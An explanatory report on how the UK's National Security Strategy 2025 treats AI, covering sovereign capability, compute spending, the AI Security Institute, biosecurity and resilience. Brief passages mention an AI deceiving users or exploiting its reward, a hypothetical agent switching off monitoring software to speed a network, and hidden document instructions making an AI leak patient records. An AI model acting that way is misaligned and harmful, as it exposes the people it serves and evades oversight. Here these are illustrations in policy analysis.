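# The UK National Security Strategy 2025 and artificial intelligence

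## What the strategy is and what it means by national security

The National Security Strategy 2025 (NSS 2025) is the British government's general plan for keeping the country safe. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments for the prime minister, published it on 24 June 2025 under the subtitle "Security for the British People in a Dangerous World". It covers borders, energy, supply chains, crime, the internet and the economy as well as the armed forces and alliances. It treats artificial intelligence mainly as a technology in which Britain should build strength, and partly as a source of danger.

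### A statement of policy

The Cabinet Office's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) is labelled a "policy paper" on its official web page. A policy paper states what ministers intend. It does not create offences or give agencies new powers, and a later government can drop it without a vote in Parliament. Ministers need legislation to bind companies. For example, the planned duty on energy, transport, health and water operators to report harmful cyber incidents within 24 hours comes from a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

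The Cabinet Office intends the strategy to identify the main challenges, describe the principles behind the government's approach, and explain what the government will do, though it gives only an outline of the last. In its March 2026 report, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (the Joint Committee), which is made up of MPs and peers, noted that most of the detail on delivery is in companion documents such as the Resilience Action Plan and the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), the externally led review of the armed forces. The Joint Committee could not work out which departments were responsible for which commitments, and it asked the government to publish an addendum naming a minister for each. Ministers replied in the Joint Committee's *Government Response* (2026) that they had assigned lead departments internally and would brief the committee, in private where necessary,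 but they did not promise to publish the names.

The gap matters in practice for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology declined to send a minister to the committee's last evidence session, in January 2026, saying that each department leads on AI within its own remit. The Secretary of State later agreed to appear, but the two sides did not find a date before the report came out.

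### Authorship and ancestry

John Bew, a historian at King's College London, led the work on the strategy. According to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where Bew is a visiting fellow, he advised the prime minister on foreign policy from 2019 to 2024, across four administrations, and wrote the two previous strategies, the Integrated Review of 2021 and the Integrated Review Refresh of 2023. Both were published under Conservative governments, and the Labour government's 2025 strategy keeps much of his approach.

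The subtitles of successive strategies give a rough idea of what changed. Reeve (2025), in *Don't look up, don't look down*, compares "a competitive age" in 2021, "a more contested and volatile world" in 2023, and a dangerous world in 2025. But in the Commons debate on publication day, recorded in Hansard's *National Security Strategy* (2025), the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said the paper bore "a remarkable resemblance" to every strategy of the past 15 years. He also complained that it had little to do with the spread of cheap military technology visible in Ukraine. Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, responded with examples of national capacity rather than weapons, citing the government's AI action plan and its funding for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

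The government means the strategy to last for the current Parliament, which began with the general election of July 2024 and can run for up to five years. The strategy also brings together other work begun since that election. According to techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025), a summary by the trade body for British technology companies, this work includes the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), an audit of relations with China, the industrial and trade strategies, and work on AI and technological advantage.

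### The world it describes, and the three pillars

The National Security Strategy 2025 starts from the premise that Britain faces an era of "radical uncertainty". The government expects great powers to compete harder, and it divides Britain's dealings with other states into confrontation, competition and cooperation. Confrontation with adversaries is mostly indirect, through means such as sabotage and cyberattack, but could become direct. Competition involves a wider set of states. Cooperation will be harder to achieve and, in the Cabinet Office summary, "arguably even more important than ever before". A country can fall into more than one category. The government regards China, for example, as a security threat, an economic opportunity and a state it has to talk to.

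The strategy presents Russia as the largest single source of threat, with China and Iran as further strategic challenges. The Joint Committee's summary lists dangers ranging from conventional war and terrorism to biological risks and the "rapid and uncontrolled pace of emerging technologies".

The government responds with a framework of three pillars. The table lists the parts of each pillar, as techUK sets them out, and the pages the Joint Committee cites for each.

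| Pillar | Parts | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Security at home | Defending UK territory; making the UK a harder target; building resilience to future threats | 21–28 |
| Strength abroad | Bolstering collective security; renewing alliances; developing new relationships in new domains | 29–40 |
| Sovereign and asymmetric capabilities | Rebuilding the defence industrial base; identifying and protecting other sovereign capabilities; pursuing asymmetric advantage | 41–50 |

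A capability is "sovereign" here, roughly, if Britain has enough control over it to use it when others withhold help. An asymmetric advantage is a strength in a chosen area that lets a smaller state offset a larger rival's overall superiority.

Most of the AI content is in the sovereign and asymmetric capabilities pillar, in which the government commits to building more national AI capacity, speeding up AI adoption in key sectors, and improving its understanding of the security risks. AI is also relevant to strength abroad, because Britain will have to obtain some technologies through reciprocal agreements with allies. Its main link to security at home is cyber security, where ministers want the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, to help make AI systems secure. This weighting suggests that the government sees AI primarily as a capability to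 acquire and only secondarily as a threat.

### How wide "national security" is

McFadden gave MPs a working definition on the day of publication. National security, he said, "means strong supply chains, controls on immigration, tackling online harm", along with energy, economic and border security, and it spans foreign and domestic policy. It also covers food, illicit finance and organised crime. Defence, meaning the armed forces, their equipment and the plans for using them, is one part of it. Three weeks later, in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), McFadden said that governments had previously thought mainly of the core budget of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and that the new strategy was meant to take a broader view.

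One reason to define national security broadly is that an adversary will attack whatever target does the most damage, regardless of which department is responsible for it. In the spring of 2025, cyberattacks disrupted the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op and hit the legal aid system, none of them military targets. Dependence is another reason, because a country that relies on others for fuel or key components gives them a means of pressure. This is why McFadden counted home-grown energy as security spending, citing the price shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A definition confined to the armed forces would also miss nearly all of AI, because private companies build the most capable models and own most of the data centres. McFadden's list of security measures included £750 million for the supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would not appear in a traditional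 defence budget.

Specialists at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, accepted much of this. Neil Melvin, its director of international security, wrote in RUSI's *National Security Strategy* reaction (2025) that the strategy gave a well-developed account of what security now depends on, including economic competitiveness and a society able to withstand shocks. Matthew Savill, its director of military sciences, welcomed the reminder that defence relies on many other departments to succeed.

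Melvin objected that the government admits it will face hard trade-offs but says little about how it will make them. If everything from subsea cables to online harm is national security, the label no longer helps a minister decide what to fund first. Melvin wanted the government to set priorities and to limit where Britain would try to act. His colleague Dan Marks found the same fault in the economic passages, which connect many policy areas but lack clear objectives, budgets and timelines.

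Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, had told the committee that the strategy needed some sort of boundary. Lord Sedwill, another former adviser, remarked to McFadden that a loose enough definition of national security could cover about a third of government. The committee's chair, Matt Western, recalled that the 2010 review, for which Ricketts was responsible, had ranked its priorities in three tiers, and asked whether the new strategy would do the same. McFadden replied by pointing to its three pillars. He said the 2010 ranking was partly a result of spending cuts, whereas the new strategy was about what Britain could do with its own strengths.

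This is not a strong answer, because pillars are categories and give no order of importance. The government was still under financial pressure, and it was ranking its priorities in the budget rather than in the strategy. To pay for more defence, it was cutting overseas aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, and McFadden told the same hearing that such decisions were "ultimately about choices".

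That choice also suggests that the broad definition is narrower in practice than it sounds. The Joint Committee found that the strategy focuses heavily on hard power and much less on preventing conflict or on soft power (influence through aid, culture and diplomacy). Reeve, writing for Rethinking Security, a network of civil society groups, goes further and describes a radical shift of resources from social spending to defence.

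One MP asked McFadden whether the strategy's broader view of national security called for broader scrutiny, given that only the Intelligence and Security Committee has the clearances to see classified material. McFadden agreed that the view was broader but did not offer to change the committee's remit.

### The 5% pledge

The government committed Britain to spending 5% of GDP, the value of what the economy produces in a year, on national security in this broad sense by 2035. It did so on the day the strategy appeared, as NATO leaders gathered for a summit where they were expected to set a new spending target. The 5% comprises 3.5% of GDP for core defence and 1.5% for wider resilience and security. McFadden told MPs that on current definitions the total would reach 4.1% by 2027.

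The interim figure of 4.1% equals the 2.6% of GDP that the Spending Review of June 2025 set for defence by 2027 plus the full 1.5% target. The government's response to the Joint Committee in June 2026 confirms that ministers expect to meet the 1.5% target by 2027, eight years early. The remaining 0.9% of GDP needed to reach 5% would therefore have to come from core defence, unless a review planned for 2029 changes the balance. techUK put the extra cost of reaching 5% at £40 billion and noted that the strategy did not explain how the government would find the money.

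The government can reach this target so quickly that people may suspect it of relabelling money it already meant to spend. The shadow foreign secretary called the plan "smoke and mirrors". When the Joint Committee asked McFadden what spending would count, he excluded schools and core policing but included rural broadband, because opponents see communications as a target. Lord Tunnicliffe then asked whether the whole cost of rebuilding a road would count if the government rebuilt it to carry tanks. McFadden said only the extra cost would. That test is sensible, but under it only the cost of making the broadband network more secure would count, and he had set no such limit on broadband.

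NATO has since settled on five headings: protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation, and strengthening the defence industrial base. "Innovation" could cover much AI research. The Joint Committee concluded that meeting the target would be a limited achievement if it added no resilience beyond what the 2025 Spending Review had already funded.

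The core defence share has caused more political damage. John Healey resigned as defence secretary in June 2026, writing in his resignation letter that the proposed defence investment plan "falls well short of what is required" (Politics.co.uk, *John Healey resigns as defence secretary*, 2026). The government published the plan on 30 June, with £298 billion over four years.

### Whom the government consulted

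The strategy relies on private technology companies. techUK, a trade body for the industry, welcomed it on publication, and techUK's national security committee praised the role it gave to industry. In evidence to the Joint Committee, however, techUK described a "shortage of formal engagement with the private sector and notably the tech industry". Two smaller suppliers, Roke and Cunning Running Software, made similar points. Rethinking Security said outside engagement had been limited to a few roundtables with experts from think tanks and universities, with civil society otherwise absent.

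The government disputes this. In April 2026, Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, said that officials had engaged "a broad spectrum of stakeholders" and considered work by think tanks, academics and industry experts (reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security*, 2026). He added that the reviews that fed into the strategy had run their own consultations. Ministers used almost the same words in their response to the committee two months later.

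Both accounts can be true. techUK is a lobby group with an interest in being consulted, and companies may well have given their views through the defence or industrial reviews. But reading an industry expert's paper is different from formal consultation, and the government has not said which technology companies it spoke to about the strategy itself. Jarvis's other example, a cyber security conference in Glasgow with 2,500 attendees, took place ten months after the strategy was published.

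### Under Andy Burnham

The strategy has remained in place since Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. In a written answer of 20 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *National Security*, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran said that the government's approach "is rooted in the 2025 National Security Strategy". She added that many of the trends it identified had since intensified, including sabotage, espionage and cyberattacks by foreign powers. She also said that Britain had reaffirmed the 5% target at NATO's Ankara summit in July.

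Burnham has been willing to change particular policies within that framework. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How UK Foreign Policy Is Changing Under Andy Burnham* (2026) describes his sanctions on Israeli settlements in the West Bank as a break with years of caution. Outside government, a progress review by Rethinking Security (2026) already included a session headed "towards the next NSS?". By early December 2026 the government had not announced a revision or replacement of the strategy.

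## AI as a source of national power

In its case for AI as a source of national power, the government argues that technology increasingly decides how states fare against each other, and that a state that depends on others for technology gives them a way to coerce it. It concludes that Britain must lead in some technologies and control some of those it relies on. Ministers have defended each step of this argument at different times, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

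### Technology and competition between states

Technology Secretary Liz Kendall made the strongest version of the claim that technology is a source of national power in a speech at RUSI in April 2026. According to the government's press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), Kendall compared AI with navies, railways and power grids, which each gave an advantage to the countries that mastered them. She said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, the computing power used to train and run models. In UK Sovereign AI's *24 months*, Kendall added that access to advanced AI is as strategically important as access to energy or ammunition. She cited cyber security as evidence, because the most capable models already help both attackers and defenders.

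AI contributes to a state's strength, but having the most advanced technology does not guarantee that a state will prevail. Sophia Gaston, a defence researcher at King's College London, told the Joint Committee in November 2025 that Western governments had concentrated on protecting the most sophisticated chips, while China had also seen the value of older ones, which go into electric cars and many other goods. British ministers eventually had to block a Chinese-owned company's takeover of a chip plant in Newport.

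Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist and co-founder of the Open Data Institute, told the same hearing that people too rarely question whether a country must build very large models to compete. Some models now run on a phone, and China is using AI across its industry, education and science. How widely a country uses AI may matter more than whether it built the best model.

RUSI (2025) interviewed 57 people who work on technology and national security, and described the race for technological supremacy as mainly between the US and China. If that race decides national power, Britain has little to gain from competing. The strategy makes more sense if technology is only one influence on national power, because a middle-sized country can then gain a good deal without coming first.

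Kendall also rejected calls to pause AI development in the speech, describing a pause as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. That is a fair worry if Britain pauses alone, but Britain seems unlikely to fall behind the leading developers if they all pause together.

### Dependence and coercion

The Cabinet Office says one aim of the strategy is "reducing our dependence on others and their ability to coerce us". There is good evidence that suppliers can use dependence to coerce buyers. Haydn Gaukroger, who ran Britain's drone programme for Ukraine, said that Chinese components had become harder to get since 2022, though Ukraine anticipated the restrictions and moved some production home. The Joint Committee pointed out that the US has been willing to use tariffs against traditional allies.

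These cases involve goods and tariffs, and an AI model is in some ways easier to withhold, because a company can end access remotely. Nobody knows whether an American company would refuse a US government order to cut Britain off. PoliticsHome asked an interviewee, who replied, "It's not clear." Amazon Web Services and Palantir have repeatedly assured Britain that they are separate from the US government, but no crisis has tested this. A cut-off would also harm the US, since other foreign customers would start looking for new suppliers. That makes one unlikely in ordinary times, but it is less reassuring in a serious dispute, and the threat of a cut-off could put pressure on Britain even if it were never carried out.

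Ministers are reluctant to apply their own warnings about dependence to the US. When the MP Mike Martin questioned Darren Jones, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, about this in January 2026, Jones replied, "I do not accept the premise of derisking", according to UK Parliament's transcript. Five months later the government told the Joint Committee that "dependencies are increasingly weaponised", while calling the US Britain's most important defence and security ally. Both statements may be sincere, and ministers have diplomatic reasons not to describe an ally as a threat. But Britain depends largely on American companies for AI, so a policy on dependence that avoids discussing the US leaves out the main case.

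### Why lead, and in what?

Even if dependence is dangerous, leadership is only one remedy. Britain could also buy from several suppliers, use models that anyone can download, or make binding agreements with allies. Kendall argued that leadership gives Britain leverage, because other countries will hesitate to cut Britain off if they need something that only Britain does well. She called this being a "keystone" in the world's technology.

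The argument is sound if Britain picks a few things that are hard to replace. Lord Tunnicliffe, a member of the committee, observed that a country of 60 million people cannot attempt everything the Americans do. Gaston wanted a state "willing to pick winners". Kendall, too, promised to focus on a few things, but her department's description of them covers most of the AI industry, from frontier research and companies to compute, skills and infrastructure. Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, saw touches of "everythingism" in this part of the strategy, meaning the habit of expecting every policy to do everything and so losing sight of the trade-offs.

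Shadbolt saw data, especially health and social care records, as a potential British strength. He feared that the government would trade access to it for computing power worth far less. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes a related criticism of the government's partnerships with large technology companies. They give Britain access to the most capable systems, but the government has not structured them to build British capacity. ai@cam recommends that the agreements include joint development and knowledge transfer.

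### What the government has committed to

Very little of the AI programme in the strategy was new. techUK lists the AI Growth Zones and the data centre at Culham in Oxfordshire among the repeated commitments. Much of the programme goes back to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Newstex's *UK government betting big on AI* recounts that Clifford had also proposed a Sovereign AI Unit to maximise Britain's stake in the most advanced AI.

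The unit's £500 million was new money in June 2025, according to the business minister Blair McDougall in *Industry* (2025). But it came from the industrial strategy, which the government published the day before the National Security Strategy. The security strategy added a reason for the spending by making computing power and AI companies part of national security as well as growth policy.

The table gives the position reported in the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) and in later announcements.

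| Commitment | Origin | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Expand sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030 | Action plan, January 2025 | £2 billion committed; Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol running since July 2025; sixfold expansion at Cambridge due by spring 2026 |
| AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and power | Action plan, January 2025 | Five zones designated by January 2026, with £28.2 billion of investment |
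| Sovereign AI Unit | Proposed January 2025, funded June 2025 | Up to £500 million; Sovereign AI Fund launched 16 April 2026 |

A government document counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met by January 2026, but listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

The compute target uses "sovereign" in a narrow sense. The progress report describes the same goal as a twentyfold expansion of public sector compute, which researchers, businesses and start-ups can use for free. Up to £250 million is for cloud capacity, which customers normally rent from a private provider, so some of this compute may not be sovereign in any strong sense. A twentyfold expansion in five years means growth of about 82% a year. Whether that increases Britain's share of the world's compute depends on how fast the five dominant companies build.

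The Growth Zones involve far more money, but most of it is private. The data centre planned at Culham would draw 100 megawatts, with an ambition to reach 500. A data centre in Britain brings jobs and is subject to British law, but its owner still decides which customers to serve.

The Sovereign AI Fund is aimed more directly at control. Kendall launched it at the self-driving company Wayve (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). Its £500 million matches the unit's original budget, so it appears to be the same money rather than an addition. An early investment went into OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery. The fund's broader purpose is to help British companies grow. This addresses a weakness Gaston described, that Britain produces excellent start-ups, but they struggle to become medium-sized firms and foreign buyers acquire them.

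The £500 million fund will not achieve much if public bodies do not buy their AI from young British companies. ai@cam found that public services default to established technology companies, which leaves the young ones without the large early customers they need.

The government has since added a *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which covers the design of advanced chips and helps British firms to develop and scale their technology at home. The strategy itself includes at least £86 billion for research and innovation by the end of the decade, but this total covers all of science and technology and gives little indication of how much AI will get.

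### Leadership, control and leverage

Ministers tend to run together technology leadership, sovereign capability and asymmetric advantage. A country can have any one of them without the others.

Technology leadership means being ahead of competitors. Kendall called Wayve the global leader in its branch of AI, but Wayve is also backed by foreign carmakers and the world's four leading semiconductor companies, and its success does not by itself give the British state any control. Sovereign capability means having that control. Britain could have it even with an outdated model, if it owned the machines, held a copy of the model and employed people who could maintain it. Asymmetric advantage means having leverage. Finkelstein treated asymmetry as one feature of a broader "strategic advantage", which he described as a lasting and asymmetric edge that "competitors cannot easily replicate, substitute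 or remove".

According to techUK, the government accepts in the strategy that complete independence will not always be possible in AI or quantum computing. It wants a baseline of sovereign capability and, beyond that, a stronger asymmetric position among its allies.

The Integrated Review of 2021 had a simpler scheme called "own, collaborate, access". Britain would own a technology if it could lead from discovery to manufacture, collaborate if it had something distinctive to offer a joint effort, and otherwise gain access by acquiring it from abroad. Finkelstein said some of the 2025 terminology comes from the Integrated Review, and before that from a paper he helped write.

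The newer approach suits AI better in one respect, because an AI system has many layers, and Britain might buy the chips, share the research and do its own testing. But the 2021 scheme pushed officials towards a choice. ADS, the trade body for defence and aerospace companies, told the committee that the 2025 strategy does not explain which capabilities Britain will own outright and which will depend on partners.

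The strategy is more precise about defence equipment than about AI. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, read out its list: the nuclear deterrent, nuclear submarines and cryptography, then weapons and vehicles needing "varied levels of autonomy", then materials such as steel and semiconductors. He still found it "a bit vague". For AI, the government promises only a baseline and has not said what that baseline is.

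### A term without a definition

The Joint Committee found that the government has no agreed written definition of a sovereign capability. This emerged when Baroness Kidron asked Jones how much of the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million would go to national security, and what he meant by sovereignty, given concern that American interests dominated the unit. Jones offered his own definition, "skills, capabilities and control over key infrastructure assets", then talked about replacing old government computers, but did not say how much would go to national security. He later said the government had "the pieces of the puzzle" in its various strategies but had not written "a neat sentence".

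When asked in Parliament in October 2025 about progress in identifying sovereign capabilities, the defence minister Luke Pollard pointed to the new Defence Industrial Strategy. But the committee found no definition of sovereign capabilities in that strategy.

The House of Lords Library reports little agreement on what digital sovereignty looks like or what it should achieve, but the committee's witnesses offered ways to make the concept usable.

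Shadbolt proposed that a country with sovereign AI capability should be able to develop, host, understand, test and govern AI systems. He particularly emphasised the ability to find failures, such as a system that deceives its users or exploits flaws in the way its developers reward it. This test is useful because it defines the vague word "sovereign" through abilities that someone can check.

Finkelstein argued that officials should imagine particular threats and work out from them what Britain needs, because nobody can set the right baseline by looking at a technology alone. He thought Britain needed enough scientific knowledge to be a "smart customer", check its supply chains and, if necessary, start building for itself, but did not think it needed some capacity in every technology. He warned that the government does not know where its skills shortages are.

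Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore who works for the defence start-up Tiberius Aerospace, warned in written evidence that partnerships can give another party a "strategic veto". Britain might own equipment while someone else can delay or deny the software updates, parts or support it needs in a crisis. Crawford wanted a framework separating capabilities that need assured national control from those where Britain can rely on allies. His employer could gain from a preference for British suppliers, but he did not argue for self-sufficiency, and he supported continued nuclear cooperation with the US.

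These proposals are compatible. Finkelstein's scenarios cover what Britain needs to protect, the abilities Shadbolt describes concern what it can do, and the veto Crawford describes concerns who could stop it. The committee asked the government to write a definition that sets out levels of sovereignty, state which technologies it wanted at each level, and set an order of priority.

### The government's refusal

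The government declined in its June 2026 response. It said that sovereign capability needs "a flexible approach" instead of a strict definition, because circumstances change. It argued that a published list could become outdated, and could reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile states and its strengths to competitors. It added that businesses already get certainty from the eight priority sectors in the Industrial Strategy, the 17 sensitive areas where ministers can scrutinise foreign investment, and the then forthcoming Defence Investment Plan.

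The concern about secrecy is reasonable for a detailed list of weaknesses, such as foreign components for which Britain has no substitute. But the government could brief the committee on these in private, as it has offered to do on other parts of the strategy. Secrecy is also no reason to withhold a definition. Defining sovereign AI as the ability to develop, host, understand, test and govern a system would not reveal to an adversary which of these Britain can do.

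The worry that a list would become outdated has the same limitation. Finkelstein agreed that any list must keep changing, and he doubted that the strategy was the best place for one. He proposed continuous analysis, much more detailed than what the government has now. A definition based on abilities would also last longer than a list of products.

The government offers its investment rules and Industrial Strategy as alternatives. A company can learn from the first which sales ministers might block and from the second which sectors they favour, but neither explains how much control Britain wants over a particular AI system. Both are also published lists of strategically important areas, which weakens the general objection to publishing lists.

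A better argument for refusing to define "sovereign", which the government did not make, is that once the word has an official meaning that attracts money, every supplier will try to earn the label, and officials may buy worse products because they qualify. ADS and techUK, which told the committee that the lack of clarity hampers research planning, represent companies that would compete for that money. Even so, ministers use the word to justify spending. In April 2026 Kendall described AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". Her description gives the policy's purpose but no way to tell whether the £500 million has achieved it.

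### An illustration: an American model in a British data centre

A hypothetical case shows how Shadbolt's test would work. A council's social care service uses an American company's frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, to summarise case files. The model runs in a data centre in Britain, and the company keeps control of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

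Britain did not develop the model and could not quickly build an equal, but it does have some domestic alternatives. Parsers VC's *Britain Forges AI Sovereignty* describes Lumen Sovereign, from the British firm Cosine, as the country's first sovereign frontier model. The council would need to find out whether Lumen Sovereign, or a freely downloadable model, did the job well enough.

Britain only partly *hosts* the system. The building is in Britain and the case files don't have to leave the country, but the company can withdraw its licence or stop supplying updates, which is a civilian version of Crawford's veto.

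The UK's ability to understand the model is also partial. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. They have the expertise, but the American company knows far more about how it trained the model and decides how much to share.

Britain is strongest at testing AI. The institute had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, and the council can check the summaries against its own files without anyone's permission. It would have to repeat those checks whenever the company changed the model.

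Britain can govern how the council uses the system through data protection law, the contract and the council's power to switch it off. But the company decides how to train the next version and when to retire this one, and it is also subject to American law.

Britain has most of the ability to test AI, some of the ability to host, understand and govern it, and little ability to develop it. Whether that is enough depends on the threat, as Finkelstein argued. A model in a British data centre may keep working if someone cuts the undersea cables to America, but hosting it in Britain won't help if the company withdraws the licence. The council will then need another model that it has already tested and can run without the company's consent.

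## AI as a threat: the AI Security Institute, biosecurity and resilience

Britain is stronger in testing than in any other part of AI, and testing is also most of what the government offered in the strategy against the dangers of AI. The Cabinet Office gave those dangers little space in the 55-page document. techUK identifies three strands in the AI agenda, and only the one on understanding security risks treats AI as a danger. That strand commits ministers to learning about the danger but not to any particular action against it.

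techUK also lists about ten more specific AI commitments. One concerns the AI Security Institute, which the government promised to maintain and to keep attractive to talented staff. Two others have some bearing on safety: support for firms that check other companies' AI products, and the National Cyber Security Centre's work on securing AI systems. Most of the rest deal with data centres, investment and adoption. The government's view of AI as a threat is easier to find in the institute's own remit and in its separate plans for biosecurity and resilience.

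### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. These included the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

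The government also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office. The team's tasks include finding ways to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI, and the government also planned a law against owning tools optimised for that purpose. The institute's new partners included the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, which would help it assess the risks of frontier AI.

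As the government used the term in 2025, AI security is mainly about people who use AI to do harm. AI safety covers that as well as harm from the system's own behaviour. A gang using a model to write malicious software is a security problem. If a company asks an AI agent to speed up its network, and the agent switches off the monitoring software because it slows the network, that is a safety problem. Nobody meant any harm, but the company may be just as exposed.

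"AI security" also has the more technical meaning of protecting AI systems from attack. For example, someone might hide instructions in a document so that an AI system reading it leaks patient records.

Kyle argued that the new name "better reflects" what the team had always done. In a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said other parts of his department dealt with bias, for instance by funding work on fairer systems. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. Ministers also had an economic argument, as they expected people to use AI more readily if they trusted that somebody was checking it for serious dangers.

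Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", though he described a renewed focus and a new team in the same announcement. These statements are consistent if the changes were mostly to the institute's name, its partners and its work on crime. Kyle still treated the behaviour of AI systems themselves as a concern, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves". But he raised this near the end of his statement, long after weapons and crime.

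The institute's later work supports Kyle's claim of continuity. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of tests covering cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, safeguards, influence on people, and autonomous behaviour. Autonomous behaviour is a safety subject under any definition, so the institute's work is broader than its name suggests. Even in government, not everyone uses the name. In January 2026, according to UK Parliament's transcript, a government witness told the Joint Committee about the work of the "AI Safety Institute".

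### The AI Now Institute's objection

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the technology industry, was uneasy about the defence partnership. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Khlaaf argued that these models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute investigating such risks, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

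The announcement only partly supported the first of these worries, because the government described the job with Dstl as assessing risks and did not mention deploying AI. But Khlaaf was right about the direction of policy, since four months later ministers promised in the strategy to speed up AI adoption in defence and security.

The institute's independence is a harder problem. The government announced the institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to explore uses of AI in public services. The institute also relies on developers' cooperation. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that it has early access to models because developers respect it. This reliance on goodwill gives the institute a reason not to offend the companies it tests. But if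 it did not work with them, it could test only models the public can already use, and would find dangers too late. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, but the strategy is a policy paper and could not create one.

### Biosecurity

The government used the strategy to announce a £1 billion network of National Biosecurity Centres. Biosecurity means protection against harmful biological agents, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* presents the network as part of a package to strengthen sovereign capabilities.

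The network involves Dstl, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the UK Health Security Agency, which already worked together. In an October 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), Dan Jarvis said that the network would "strengthen and formalise" their cooperation.

Some of the building work is overdue maintenance. The high-containment animal health laboratories at Weybridge in Surrey will join the network. The UK government said it had inherited them in poor condition, and it has also announced a billion-pound investment in them. If this is the same billion, most of the network's money will go on replacing old animal health laboratories. That would still be worth doing, because many human diseases start in animals, but it would leave little for work aimed specifically at engineered pathogens.

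The other main measures date from the previous government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The UK government's press release *Dowden* promised a National Biosurveillance Network to spot outbreaks early. According to The Stack's *Far from watertight*, the plan was to combine reports of symptoms with data from wastewater and air sensors, and to feed the results into a "Biothreats Radar" in the government's situation centre. The NHS is also using metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a patient's sample, which lets doctors identify an infection without guessing which germ to test for. This would be especially useful against a new or altered pathogen, for which no standard test exists.

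Dowden's announcement also included microbial forensics, which traces a biological agent to its origin. Scientists compare the agent's genome with those of known strains and look for signs of engineering or of a particular laboratory. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) describes a Microbial Forensics Consortium set up for this purpose. Officials hope that it will deter attacks as well as help investigators, because a state that expects to be identified has more to lose by attacking. It will do less to deter a small group that wants credit for an attack or doesn't expect to survive it.

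The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report July 2025* (2026) states that a Moderna vaccine factory had opened at Harwell in Oxfordshire and that ministers had pledged significant investment to build the biosecurity network. A year after the strategy, the network was still largely a funding commitment.

King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* criticises the wider programme for relying too heavily on technical solutions and treating behavioural research as secondary. The criticism is fair. Laboratories and sensors dominate the programme, but early detection saves lives only if people believe the warning and act on it, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed.

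### Where AI and biological weapons meet

The explicit link between AI and biological weapons comes from outside the National Security Strategy. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy lists biosecurity and emerging technologies separately in its summary of the threats in the document. The government describes the biosecurity network as a defence against deliberate, accidental and natural incidents, and does not link it to AI.

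In February 2025, Kyle put biological weapons near the top of the institute's list of risks. The Biological Security Strategy had warned in 2023 that the combination of AI and bioscience had created a new "cyberbiosecurity risk". The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list reducing the risk that people use AI to develop bioweapons among that strategy's successes to date.

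The separation matters more for deciding how much to spend than for responding to an outbreak, since a laboratory can sequence a virus without knowing whether its maker used a chatbot. If AI makes an attack more likely, early detection and vaccines are worth more than past outbreaks would suggest, so the people planning the centres need to know what the institute is finding. Dstl is well placed to tell them because it belongs to the biosecurity network and is a partner of the institute.

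### Resilience

The UK government (2025) published a Resilience Action Plan two weeks after the strategy. Resilience here means the ability of the state, services and the public to withstand and recover from shocks. The plan covers areas including flood defences, telecommunications and the local forums in which emergency services and councils prepare for disasters. AI was much more prominent in the July 2026 update. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) reports that the government used the update to blame frontier AI for increasing the speed and scale of cyberattacks, and to promise a National Cyber Action Plan.

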